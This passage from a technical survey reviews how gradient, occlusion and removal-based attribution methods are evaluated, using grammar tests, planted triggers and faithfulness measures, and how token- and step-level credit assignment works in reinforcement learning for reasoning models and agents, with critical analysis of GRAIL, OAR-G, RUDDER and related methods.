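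A linear classifier with two places for the signal has the same problem:

z = 5·x1 + 5·x2

If the signal is in the first position, the input is (1, 0). The gradient is (5, 5), but the contributions are 5 and 0. The gradient correctly shows that a signal in either position would raise the logit by the same amount, but it will mislead a reader who wants to know which position raised the logit for this input.

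In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues trained very small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers at different places in a sequence. In the addition task, each number's contribution should be the number itself. Gradient times input and occlusion both passed this test perfectly and gave almost no credit to the other steps.

The plain gradient can't pass the addition test, because an LSTM can solve the task by adding up the same entry of the input from each step. The gradient is then equal at every step, whatever the numbers are. Addition is easy for gradient times input, because the function is linear. Subtraction is harder, since the network has to remember which number came first. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which repeats these tests, warns that even passing the subtraction test doesn't make a method suitable for every complex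 task.

### Grammar as the answer key

For language models, grammar gives an approximate answer to which words should score highest. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, gave models the start of a sentence and had them predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. If the model predicts a singular verb, a singular noun should score higher than every plural noun. They ran a similar test on the gender of pronouns, and random scores pass either test about half the time.

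The "vanilla" version is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. On a transformer it passed 55% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset, and 84% to 99% of the time with SmoothGrad. On an LSTM it passed only 29% to 45% of the time.

Results below 50% suggest that the scores contain information but have the wrong sign. On one dataset, where each sentence has exactly one singular and one plural noun, the LSTM's scores passed 30% of the time. Reversing every sign would have raised that to about 70%.

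In a preliminary comparison, the norm did much worse than the dot product, contrary to the results on BERT and RoBERTa. The test may partly explain this, because a plural noun can strongly oppose a singular verb, and the norm gives it a high score as it would a noun that supports the verb. In their later test of verb agreement, Arras and colleagues checked only whether the subject was among the top two tokens, so an unsigned score like the norm could pass.

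Ding and Koehn describe this as a test of plausibility, because a model can choose the right verb for the wrong reason. They tested faithfulness separately, by checking whether the scores stayed similar after changes that shouldn't affect how the model decides. In one such test, they trained a smaller model to imitate the original. For the transformer, the vanilla scores of the two models had an average correlation of 0.10 to 0.29, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for SmoothGrad. But the smaller model had four layers instead of 16, so it may have learned to decide differently.

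### Planted triggers

A planted trigger gives a more certain answer than grammar, because the researchers have trained the model to obey it. Yang and colleagues designed their planted-trigger image benchmark, on which logits did better than probabilities in an earlier section, to avoid the weaknesses of both deletion and retraining. They argue that a test should leave the model unchanged, avoid unfamiliar inputs, have a verifiable answer, and use a measure that responds to errors in the scores.

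Retraining violates the first requirement, and ordinary deletion violates the second. The benchmark adds the trigger to a clean photograph. It then tests a ranking by restoring the original pixels where the scores are highest and checking whether the misclassification stops. If the ranking is right, the restored image is close to a natural photograph, with no grey holes.

Planted cues are unusually simple and strong, which is a weakness of testing with planted answers. Madsen and colleagues object that a model may behave very differently on inputs with a planted cue than on ordinary ones.

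### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

An auditor has a harder task than the researchers in these tests, who know which token they planted and only have to check its rank. The auditor has to notice from the scores that something is wrong.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers that verifiably relied on planted artefacts, and asked whether explanations would reveal this to a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for artefacts such as a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. Some maps also wrongly indicated that a model relied on an artefact.

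A small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) shows why a correct map may not help. A network learned to tell cats from cars with the help of a white marker in one corner. The gradient was highest on the marker in 96% of the pictures that had one, and in the same corner in 56% of the pictures that didn't. The source is a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, so the percentages are only illustrative.

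As with the two-place classifier, the gradient shows where the network would respond to a change in the input. Someone who knows about the marker will see a highlight in an empty corner as a clear warning, but anyone else will take it for noise. Birchfield concludes that users can find a shortcut with such maps only if they know to check for it.

Text may be easier to check than images in one respect, because a person can read an odd word that scores high. But if a classifier relies on sentence length or a formal tone, there is no single word for the scores to highlight, just as no single pixel shows a blur. An auditor could list the highest-scoring steps across thousands of sequences, which should make a recurring cue stand out. Adding a suspected cue to sequences that lack it and rerunning the classifier is a much stronger test than the scores.

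### A measure that could not tell methods apart

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 scoring methods on eight image classifiers, from an ordinary convolutional network to recent kinds of transformer. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, replaces a random set of pixels, records how much the output changes and adds up the scores of those pixels. After 20 repetitions, it computes the correlation between the changes and the sums.

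For the plain gradient, the average correlation ranged from −0.027 to 0.048 across the eight networks. The other methods' averages were also close to zero, all between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

The settings make near-zero correlations likely even for a good method. Each set contained 224 features scattered at random, less than half a per cent of the picture, so the sets had similar total scores and barely affected the output. With 20 repetitions, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the spread between pictures was 0.22 to 0.25.

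The team also took absolute values of all the scores first, which hides whether removing a pixel should raise or lower the output.

The result shows that this measure can't rank the methods with these settings. It is not evidence that the gradient is unfaithful, and a slight lead for one method would not have been evidence of faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the standard settings and leave larger sets and more repetitions to future work.

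How well the gradient located objects depended on which measure they used. On four of the transformers, the gradient's highest point fell inside a box around the object 58% to 65% of the time, close to the 61% for a random point. But on the same four networks, 28% to 32% of the total score fell within the object's exact outline, well above the 18% for a random map.

### Why the tests disagree

The toy classifier with two redundant steps shows how either of two rankings can score better. At the input (1, 1, −0.5), ranking by gradient puts x3 first, with x1 and x2 tied at zero, while ranking by contribution puts x1 and x2 first. For the planted-answer test, suppose x1 and x2 are the planted cue.

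| Test | Gradient ranking | Contribution ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the top step by 0.01 | logit changes by 0.02 | no change |
| Delete the top step | logit falls by 1 | no change |
| Delete the top two steps | logit falls by 1 | logit falls by 4 |
| Find the planted cue in the top two | one of two steps | both steps |

The small-change test measures sensitivity, which is what the gradient measures, so the gradient does best by definition. The deletion test measures the effect of removing steps, and which method does best depends on how many steps are removed at once. The planted-answer test measures whether a method finds what determines the label, so the high score for x3 counts as an error even though the classifier does respond to x3.

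Retraining the classifier after deleting a step would instead test whether the remaining steps can still predict the label. If x1 and x2 always had the same value in the training data, removing just one of them would not reduce a retrained classifier's accuracy. Tests based on grammar or object outlines favor scores that look plausible.

A method's average rank over several of these tests is therefore hard to interpret. This is another reason to test a particular claim directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise.

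## Scoring the steps of reasoning traces and agents

A language model may write thousands of tokens to solve a maths problem, and an automatic check then marks the final answer right or wrong. People who train the model want to know which tokens to encourage, and people who investigate a failure want to know which step to read first. *CreditFilter* (2026) calls the first question the central open problem in training models on automatically checked answers. Many proposed solutions score each step by its importance to a predicted outcome, so their designers must again choose between sensitivity, contribution and removal effect, and when the scores are used in training, a poor choice also affects what the model learns.

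### Sharing out a predicted return

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) worked on agents in games, where a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. They trained an LSTM to predict the total reward, or return, from the sequence of states and actions. They then divided the prediction among the steps and gave each step its share as an immediate reward.

Earlier methods had improved agents by following the gradient of a predicted return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues rejected this mainly because a gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. They considered three ways to measure contributions. One was integrated gradients. Another was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They preferred the simplest, the difference between successive predictions:

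score of step t = (predicted return after step t) − (predicted return before step t)

Suppose a win is worth 1, and the prediction starts at 0.5 and is 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 1 after four successive steps. The steps' scores are 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, the total change in the prediction. The third step gets a negative score even though the agent won.

The other two methods score a step partly by what happened later, so the same action in the same situation can get different rewards in different runs, which makes the rewards noisy. The difference between two successive predictions depends only on the steps so far, and errors the predictions share cancel out.

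The method also adds any remainder at the end of the run, so that every run keeps its original total. Poor scores can therefore make the best strategy harder to find, but they don't change which strategy is best.

The team calls one remaining problem "explaining away". If an agent picks up a key and the screen shows the key from then on, a network can predict the win from the last screen without using the moment of the pickup. To counter this, the team feeds the network the changes between successive states, since the key appears as a change only once. In the Atari games, however, the network also received the current frame, which could still show the key.

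The change in predicted return from one step to the next also includes luck. If an agent opens a file and finds that the task is easy, the predicted return jumps, although opening the file did not make the task easy. Shen and colleagues' reruns of a coding agent measure the same kind of difference, but many reruns from each point average out the luck that comes later.

RUDDER learned faster than a standard method on 32 of 52 Atari games and slower on the other 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. The advantage was clearest in games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the LSTM struggles with very long sequences and that the redistributed rewards can be spurious.

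### Inspecting a learned reward

Michaud and colleagues used gradients to inspect reward functions, not to train agents. One of these functions was the grid-game network from an earlier section, whose output depended only on whether a goal was visible after the move. Its rewards were wrong when the game had two goals, yet agents trained on them did almost as well in that game as agents trained on the true rewards. The network still gave a slightly higher reward for standing on a goal than for standing elsewhere, which was enough to train the agents.

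For Atari games, the team blurred patches of the screen instead of taking gradients, because the relevant objects cover many pixels. In Seaquest, the reward network relied most consistently on the score display. It could predict a reward just from a change in the digits. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the network relied on the ball.

Hiding the score made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, but an agent trained on that noisy reward still earned 540 points, 58% of the 934 earned with the true reward. With the score visible, agents earned 712 points with the learned reward and 1,746 with the true one, or 41%. Removing the most salient feature therefore didn't make the learned reward less useful relative to the true one.

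Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but not which behaviour is best, while swapping the rewards for the best and second-best outcomes may change the outputs only slightly but the behaviour a lot. Saliency can show what a reward function depends on, but it can't predict how an agent trained on that function will act. Michaud and colleagues also warn that these methods could give a false sense of security.

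### GRAIL: gradients as training weights

GRPO, a common way to train reasoning models, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares them. In the version that Pala and colleagues use, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is filler or part of the decisive calculation.

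Their method, GRAIL, multiplies the advantage by a separate weight for each token:

1. Compute the loss for the final answer, L = −Σ log p(answer token), where each probability depends on all the text before that token.
2. Take the gradient g of L with respect to each token's embedding e, multiply the two number by number, and take the L2 norm of the products. This is the variant of gradient times input that has no sign.
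3. Take the logarithm of each score and convert the results to z-scores within the attempt.
4. Set the weight to 1 + 0.5z, with a minimum of 0.5 and a maximum of 5.

The team then corrects some weights by hand. Answer tokens often get low scores, so they receive the maximum weight of 5. The markers that introduce the answer can score highly just because they are close to it, so they get a neutral weight of 1. Tokens after the answer can't affect it, but they also get a weight of 1, because training less on them might leave the model less certain about when to stop.

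The hand-set weight of 5 is larger than almost any weight the formula produces. For example, a reasoning token that scores two standard deviations above average gets a weight of 2.

The table shows average accuracy over six sets of maths problems, in per cent.

| Model | Uniform credit | GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.20 | 58.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.72 | 62.04 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 19.27 | 22.88 |
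| OctoThinker-8B | 23.00 | 26.82 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.18 | 50.73 |

The average gain in accuracy is 3.60 percentage points, and training took 49% to 60% longer on the four models the team timed. Accuracy rose in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and problem set, and a statistical test on these pairs gives p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The test treats the pairs as independent, but the six results for each model share the same training runs, and one lucky run would raise all six. The team lists only one random seed, so we don't know how much accuracy varies between runs.

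Small problem sets also have a large effect on the average. With three tries at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 33 to 43 out of 90. The ten additional correct answers account for 1.85 points of the model's 4.32-point average gain.

The team also tried applying the weights to only some of the attempts:

| Attempts with gradient weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
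|---|---|---|
| None (uniform credit) | 55.20 | 57.72 |
| Correct only | 53.33 | 58.20 |
| Wrong only | 58.86 | 62.04 |
| All | 58.15 | 58.79 |

The main results for the two Qwen3 models match those of the version that weights only the wrong attempts. When the weights applied to all attempts, the gain on Qwen3-8B was 1.07 points instead of 4.32. When they applied only to correct attempts, Qwen3-4B did worse than with uniform credit. Reporting the best of three versions on the same problems used to compare them tends to overstate the gain.

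### Does better training mean correct credit?

Pala and colleagues suggest that GRAIL works because wrong attempts have high gradients near the logical error. Their evidence is that training improved and that the weights in the middle of the reasoning were higher in wrong attempts than in correct ones. This evidence is indirect because they did not compare the weights with the positions of known errors.

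The gradient can't identify an error, because L measures how likely the model was to give the answer it gave, whether or not that answer was right. Suppose a model has to work out 3 × 5 + 4 and writes: "3 × 5 = 15. 15 + 4 = 18. Checking, 15 + 4 = 19. The answer is 18." The first "18" made the final answer more likely, the "19" made it less likely, and both were calculated from the correct "15". All three could score highly, and because the final answer is wrong, training would then strongly discourage all three, including the check that gave the right answer.

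A signed score might separate "18" from "19", but the norm discards the sign. The weights are also never negative, so they can't reverse the penalty for a good step in a failed attempt. In GRAIL, such a step still gets at least half the usual penalty.

A token's position explains part of its weight. Weights were highest in the first and last tenths of the reasoning. As an earlier section showed, this U-shape can appear even in untrained transformers. Pala and colleagues say that tokens at both ends have high gradients regardless of what they mean. It would help to have one control that gives every token the average weight for its position and another that shuffles the weights within each attempt, but the paper reports neither.

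The higher weights in the middle of wrong attempts might also come from the normalisation. As written, the formula computes the mean and standard deviation over all tokens, including those after the answer, whose gradient is zero. Suppose there are 90 reasoning tokens, half with a log score of 1 and half with −1. Normalised on their own, they get weights of 1.5 and 0.5. If ten tokens follow the answer and the constant that prevents log 0 is 0.00000001, those ten have log scores of −18.4, and the reasoning tokens' weights become 1.25 and 1.08. So if wrong attempts tend to continue for longer after the answer, their reasoning would get higher weights even if the gradient had located no errors.

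That would also increase the total penalty for wrong attempts, which might affect training by itself. Lafuente-Mercado makes the weights in each attempt add up to 1 to separate the effect of redistributing credit from the effect of rescaling it.

Some evidence suggests that GRAIL's scores matter. Taking the gradient at deeper layers instead of at the embeddings lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 58.15 to 56.01, 55.05 and finally 53.41, which is below the accuracy with uniform credit. The hand-set weights were presumably the same in all four runs, so they can't explain the fall. *TIDE* (2026), which tests a different weighting method, found no gain over uniform credit from random weights or from weights that favour later tokens. Uneven weights alone therefore probably don't explain GRAIL's gain, although U-shaped weights remain untested.

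### OAR-G and its controls

Li and colleagues built a similar method, OAR-G, and tested it more thoroughly. Given an attempt, the model produces a distribution P₀ over possible answers. They add random noise to the embeddings to get a second distribution, P₁, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two. A token's score is |g · e|, where e is the token's embedding and g is the gradient of D with respect to e.

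The noise is necessary because D is at its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are equal, so without noise the gradient would be zero. For small noise, g is approximately a matrix of second derivatives multiplied by the noise, so the scores change with each random draw. Like GRAIL, the method measures the size of the sensitivity but not its sign, and does not use whether the answer was right.

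A second version, OAR-P, measures each token's removal effect by replacing the token with a blank and measuring how much the distribution changes. Both versions lower the weights of low-scoring tokens, raise those of high-scoring ones, and rescale all the weights to average 1. The table shows average accuracy on maths problems, in per cent.

| Model | Uniform credit | Random weights | OAR-G | OAR-P |
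|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

OAR-G came close to OAR-P's results, and its updates took 1.4 times as long as with uniform credit, compared with 4.2 times for OAR-P. The random-weight control used weights from 0 to 1, so it also halved the average update unless the team rescaled them.

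Li and colleagues also tested whether the scores pick out tokens that affect the final answer. They took correct solutions, replaced one token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the token as pivotal. A common alternative scores tokens by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Across 500 solutions, both methods ranked pivotal tokens much higher than entropy did. This is better evidence that the scores credit the right tokens than any gain in training. But the test covers only solutions that were originally correct, and GRAIL's gains came mainly from weighting incorrect ones.

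Training results are weak evidence of how good the scores are, because a bad weighting rule can make a good scoring method look harmful. In another of their experiments, which kept OAR-G's scoring method and changed only the rule that turns scores into weights, accuracy on one set of problems ranged from 61.3% to 78.1%, compared with 75.8% for uniform credit.

When Pala and colleagues ran OAR-G on their own models, Qwen3-4B reached 57.39, above uniform credit, but Qwen3-8B reached 55.75, about two points below uniform credit.

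### Keeping the sign

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, keep the direction that GRAIL and OAR-G discard. They use a reward model, which scores whole responses, to compute a number d for each token. A positive d means that making the token more likely would raise the reward model's score, according to a first-order approximation. The weight is

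w = T · softmax(A · d / τ)

where T is the number of tokens, A is the response's advantage, τ controls how uneven the weights are, and the softmax runs over the tokens. In a good response, tokens with a high d get the most encouragement. In a bad one, tokens with a low d get the most discouragement. This could treat "18" and "19" differently in the arithmetic example, if the reward model recognises which is right.

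The number d also depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose there are two candidate tokens and the approximation puts the chosen one 2 units of reward ahead of the other. If the chosen token's probability is 0.5, d is 0.5, but if its probability is 0.9, d is only 0.036, because the same small training step has less effect on a token that is already likely.

Averaged over four training settings, the method did better than uniform credit on all four measures, one of which was the reward model's own score. The credit can only be as good as the reward model, and Xu and colleagues found that such models may judge a solution more by its consistency than by its correctness.

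### Learning which step broke a rule

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) trains simulated robots to stay within a safety limit that nobody has written down. The only feedback is whether a run, or the first part of one, was acceptable. A network reads the run and gives each step a factor f between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable, and each step's cost is −log f.

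For example, factors of 1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 give a probability of 0.45 and penalties of 0, 0.69, 0.11 and 0. These penalties are differences between successive predictions, as in RUDDER, but on a logarithmic scale. No factor can exceed 1, so a later step can't undo a violation. This suits safety limits better than coding, where an agent can fix an earlier mistake.

In the eight main tasks, the trained robots' average cost stayed within the hidden limit of 25. This took 2,749 to 5,830 labelled runs per task, while a simpler method with the same information used 6,000 or 12,000.

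The learned costs tended to peak near the step where the hidden total first passed the limit. That is a sensible place to look, but the peak doesn't measure how much each step contributed. If 26 infringements cost 1 each and the last one takes the total past the limit, that one may get most of the blame, although all 26 contributed equally. A step can also get little blame if similar steps are common in acceptable runs. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as useful substitutes to train with, not as a recovery of the true costs.

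### Removing a step and replaying the task

In some environments, researchers can test directly whether a step was needed. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a successful run, deletes one step along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant.

A failed replay does not prove that the deleted step was necessary. Suppose an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes the clothes. The detour was pointless, but deleting only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, so the task fails. The procedure handles this by testing steps in order and leaving out those it has already found redundant. Once the trip to the bathroom is removed, the return is unnecessary too. But if either of two steps would have been enough, the procedure discards the earlier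 one and labels the later one necessary.

The replay also keeps the agent's later actions fixed. If an agent reads a note that says the key is in the third drawer and then opens that drawer, the replay succeeds without the note because the agent still opens the third drawer. Wen and colleagues therefore test only actions that change the environment and label all information-gathering steps necessary by default. Shen and colleagues let the agent choose its actions again, which is necessary to find out what it would have done without the note.

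The team trained a small language model on the labels so that it could judge steps in new runs, including failed ones. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% for GRPO and 86.7% for the strongest rival method. Step labels explain only part of this gain, because the method also trains on edited versions of earlier runs, for example with redundant steps removed. Leaving out the edited runs reduced performance more than leaving out the step credit did.

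The table compares what these methods measure and what they cost.

| Method | What a step's score measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | Change in the predicted return | Training an LSTM on completed runs |
| GRAIL | Sensitivity of the given answer, unsigned | 49–60% more training time |
| OAR-G | Sensitivity of the answer distribution, unsigned | Updates take 1.4 times as long |
| OAR-P | Removal effect on the answer distribution | Updates take 4.2 times as long |
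| TraCeS | Fall in the predicted chance that a run is acceptable | Thousands of labelled runs per task |
| TrajEvolve | Effect of removal on the real outcome, with later actions fixed | About one replay per tested step |
| Reruns by Shen and colleagues | Change in the agent's real chance of success | 331 continuations per failed run |

### A benchmark for agent transcripts

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 transcripts of agents completing a task, doing something unsafe or refusing a request. Each transcript is labelled with the earlier component, such as a user message or a tool result, that mainly caused the behaviour.

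The test covered two scoring methods. Incremental attribution reveals the transcript one component at a time and records how much each addition raises the log-probability of the final behaviour, much as RUDDER does with returns. Leave-one-out attribution deletes one component from the full transcript and records how much the log-probability falls, which is a removal effect. The table shows how often each method gave the labelled cause the top score.

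| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 0.621 | 0.372 |
| Did something unsafe | 0.341 | 0.541 |
| Refused | 0.154 | 0.697 |
| All | 0.369 | 0.537 |

Which method works better depends on the behaviour, and both did worse when other components separated the cause from the behaviour. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the cause 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action and 37% of the time otherwise. For completed tasks, the rates were 100% and 12%. The 100% means little, because those transcripts had only two candidates. The 12% may be another case of explaining away, since after several tool calls the transcript shows what the user wanted even without the original request, so deleting the request changes little.

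A low success rate doesn't prove that the scores are unfaithful, because the benchmark measures whether they agree with labels, which are judgements about the cause. Language models helped to write these labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some transcripts have other plausible explanations. Shen and colleagues' reruns also showed that such judgements can be wrong about a step's real effect.

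Chen and colleagues did not test a gradient method. Adding one would take little compute, since it needs one backward pass per transcript. Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every candidate, and the longest transcript has 97 components.
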